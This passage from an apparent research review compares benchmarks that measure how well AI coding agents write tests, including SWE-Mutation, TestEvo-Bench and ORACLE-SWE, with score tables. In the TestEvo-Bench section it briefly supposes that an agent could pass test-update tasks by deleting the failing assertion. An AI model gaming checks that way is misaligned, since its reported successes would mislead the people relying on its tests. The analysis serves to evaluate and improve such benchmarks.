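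SWE-Mutation therefore also inherits any over-strict tests from the developers. One of its listed mistakes changes an error message from "Resource not found" to "The requested item does not exist". A developers' test that requires the exact original words would fail, so the mutant would enter the benchmark as wrong. A model that sensibly wrote a more flexible test would then lose credit for accepting the mutant.

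The judging step may also let through mutants it should reject. In a sample of 100 mutants, 93% compiled, and 70% of the valid ones failed a test that had exposed the original bug. Both figures should be 100% after that step, unless the sample came from an earlier stage.

Models attempt two kinds of task. In test generation they write a suite from scratch, and in test repair they improve an existing suite that misses the bug. Sun and colleagues report two main scores. The verified reproduction rate is the share of tasks on which the suite fails on the base code and passes on the reference patch. The relative detection rate covers the mutants:

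detection rate = newly rejected mutants ÷ mutants that the original suite accepted.

Test generation has no original suite, so this is the share of all mutants that the new tests reject. The table shows the results on the Python tasks, with each model running in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

| Model | Generation: reproduction | Generation: detection | Repair: reproduction | Repair: detection |
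|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.4% | 71.7% | 59.2% | 81.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 28.8% | 38.6% | 52.8% | 66.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 26.8% | 33.2% | 50.0% | 70.2% |
| GLM-4.6 | 25.4% | 42.1% | 49.8% | 73.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 20.4% | 39.1% | 58.2% | 68.4% |
| Kimi K2 | 19.2% | 45.1% | 54.4% | 74.2% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 19.2% | 28.7% | 36.4% | 39.3% |

These are all 2025 models, and newer ones would probably do better. The agent software greatly affected reproduction rates. With the simpler Mini-SWE-agent, which edits files through basic shell commands and often broke the indentation, DeepSeek-V3.1's reproduction rate on test generation halved to 10.2%, while its detection rate fell only from 39.1% to 36.2%. Performance was also worse outside Python. On test repair with Mini-SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reproduced 42.6% of the Python issues and 33.3% of those in other languages.

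Sun and colleagues also compared their mutants with simpler ones, using tests that models generated with Mini-SWE-agent. On average, the tests rejected 71% of mutants made by mechanical rules, 55% of those that Claude wrote from a few examples, and 40% of SWE-Mutation's own. Six of the seven models scored between 72% and 75% on the mechanical mutants, but between 33% and 64% on SWE-Mutation's, so the harder mutants show much larger differences between models. Some of the drop in scores is due to selection, because only SWE-Mutation's mutants had to pass model-written tests to be included.

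Claude models might have had an advantage on mutants that another Claude model wrote. To check, Sun and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-Coder produce new sets of mutants, and no model's detection rate changed by more than 1.5 points.

The two scores can't be combined. The detection rate doesn't require a suite to pass on the reference patch, so a suite that rejects everything would score 100%. With Mini-SWE-agent, DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote suites that met both reproduction conditions on 51 of the 500 generation tasks. Each task has at most five mutants, so those suites could have rejected at most 255 mutants. A detection rate of 36.2% means that the model's tests rejected about 600, so more than half of the rejections must have come from suites that passed on the base code or failed on the correct code. Suites that passed on the base code may still contain useful tests, like the one at 49,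 but rejecting a wrong fix shouldn't count if the suite also fails on the correct code.

### TestEvo-Bench and redundant tests

An agent may have to write tests for a change that is already in the code. *TestEvo-Bench* (Wang, Wang and Nie, 2026) contains 746 test-generation tasks and 509 test-update tasks collected from the histories of open-source Java projects. In a generation task, the agent sees the new code and a list of changed functions, and adds tests for the new behaviour. The tests must pass on the new code and fail on the old. A test that passes on both is called redundant.

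One task concerns a function in jCasbin, an access control library, that checks whether text contains an `eval(...)` expression. The old version recognised the expression only if it was the entire text, and the new version finds it anywhere. A test that tries only `eval(test)` should pass on both versions and be redundant. The developers' test also tries a longer text with the expression at the end, which only the new version handles.

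Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 77.5%, and 19.9% of their tests were redundant. Under 3% failed to compile or failed on the new code, so redundancy was by far their most common fault. It was also common for the other two agents, at 17.4% and 19.2%. The instructions required every agent to write tests that fail on the old version. But the agents worked in a copy of the new code, where redundant tests also pass, so they would have had to restore the old code to detect them.

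The 77.5% may be too high, because a compile error on the old code counts as a failure, so a test can count as a success just by referencing a function that the old code lacks.

Wang and colleagues also ran the tests on up to ten mechanical mutants of the changed lines per file. The agents' tests that passed on the new code rejected 55% to 57% of the mutants, depending on the agent, compared with 54% to 55% for the developers' tests. By this measure, the agents' tests were as thorough as the developers'. Both sets of rates are low partly because each test ran alone, so a mutant counted as surviving even if another test in the file would have caught it.

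The update tasks start with an old test that the code change has broken, and the agent has to repair it. The repaired test succeeds if it passes on the new code, and it isn't run on the old code. An agent could therefore succeed by deleting the assertion that fails. The top score was 74.6%. The agents probably didn't do this very often, since their updated tests rejected 45% to 46% of mutants, and the developers' tests rejected 46% to 48%.

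### How many tests pass both kinds of check

The table sets the best reported scores beside each other, along with SWEPatchTest's results for GPT-5.6-sol.

| Benchmark | Fails on the base code, passes on the fix | Result on wrong fixes |
|---|---|---|
| SWT-Bench | 80.7% | Not measured |
| TestEvo-Bench (generation) | 77.5% | 56.6% of mutants rejected, each test alone |
| SWE-Mutation (generation) | 40.4% | 71.7% of mutants rejected |
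| SWEPatchTest | 59.3% | 9.2% of tasks with every other patch also judged correctly |

The rows use different tasks, models and wrong fixes, so the scores can't rank the benchmarks by difficulty. Only the SWEPatchTest row shows how many suites pass both checks. About one in six of the suites that passed the first check also gave the correct result on every other patch. This is harder than only rejecting wrong fixes, because the suites must also accept the correct alternatives.

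SWE-Mutation and TestEvo-Bench could provide a better comparison from their existing runs by considering only the tests that fail on the old code and pass on the correct code, and reporting the share of mutants those tests reject.

### What a good test is worth to an agent

A test that reproduces the issue can also help an agent write the fix. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *ORACLE-SWE*, measured this by giving SWE-agent one extra piece of information at a time on tasks from SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench-Live and SWE-Bench Pro. These are the results for the bug-fixing tasks:

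| Extra information | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 23.2% |
| Existing tests that must keep passing | 29.2% |
| Where to edit the code | 37.1% |
| Which functions the fix should call | 37.7% |
| The function calls that lead to the bug | 39.8% |
| A test that reproduces the issue | 67.3% |

The reproduction test also helped most on new features and on tasks that reorganise code. However, the agent was given the benchmarks' own fail-to-pass tests, the same ones used to grade its patch. Li and colleagues read 50 of the patches and had GPT-5 check the rest, and found none that satisfied the tests without solving the issue. When they replaced the tests with a written summary of what the tests required, the benefit fell by only 4%, so the agent didn't need the test code itself. But the summary could still reveal requirements that the issue left out, such as the `edit_only` parameter in Django,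 and some of the gain may come from that.

The more convincing evidence comes from tests that an agent wrote without seeing the official ones. A stronger model wrote a reproduction test, and a weaker model used it to fix the issue. On four sets of 100 tasks, the test raised the weaker model's success rate by 19 to 28 percentage points, while no other kind of information added more than 14. The pair also did better than the stronger model alone. When the weaker model did both jobs, no kind of information raised its success rate by more than 4%, so an agent may gain little from a test that is no better than its own understanding of the issue.

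Compared with the official tests, 20.5% of the agent-written tests fully reproduced the issue, 55.5% missed some cases, and 12.5% did not reproduce it. In the remaining 11.5%, the agent could not work out how to run the project. A partial test can evidently still point an agent towards the right fix, but if the agent stops as soon as that test passes, it may leave the cases it missed broken.
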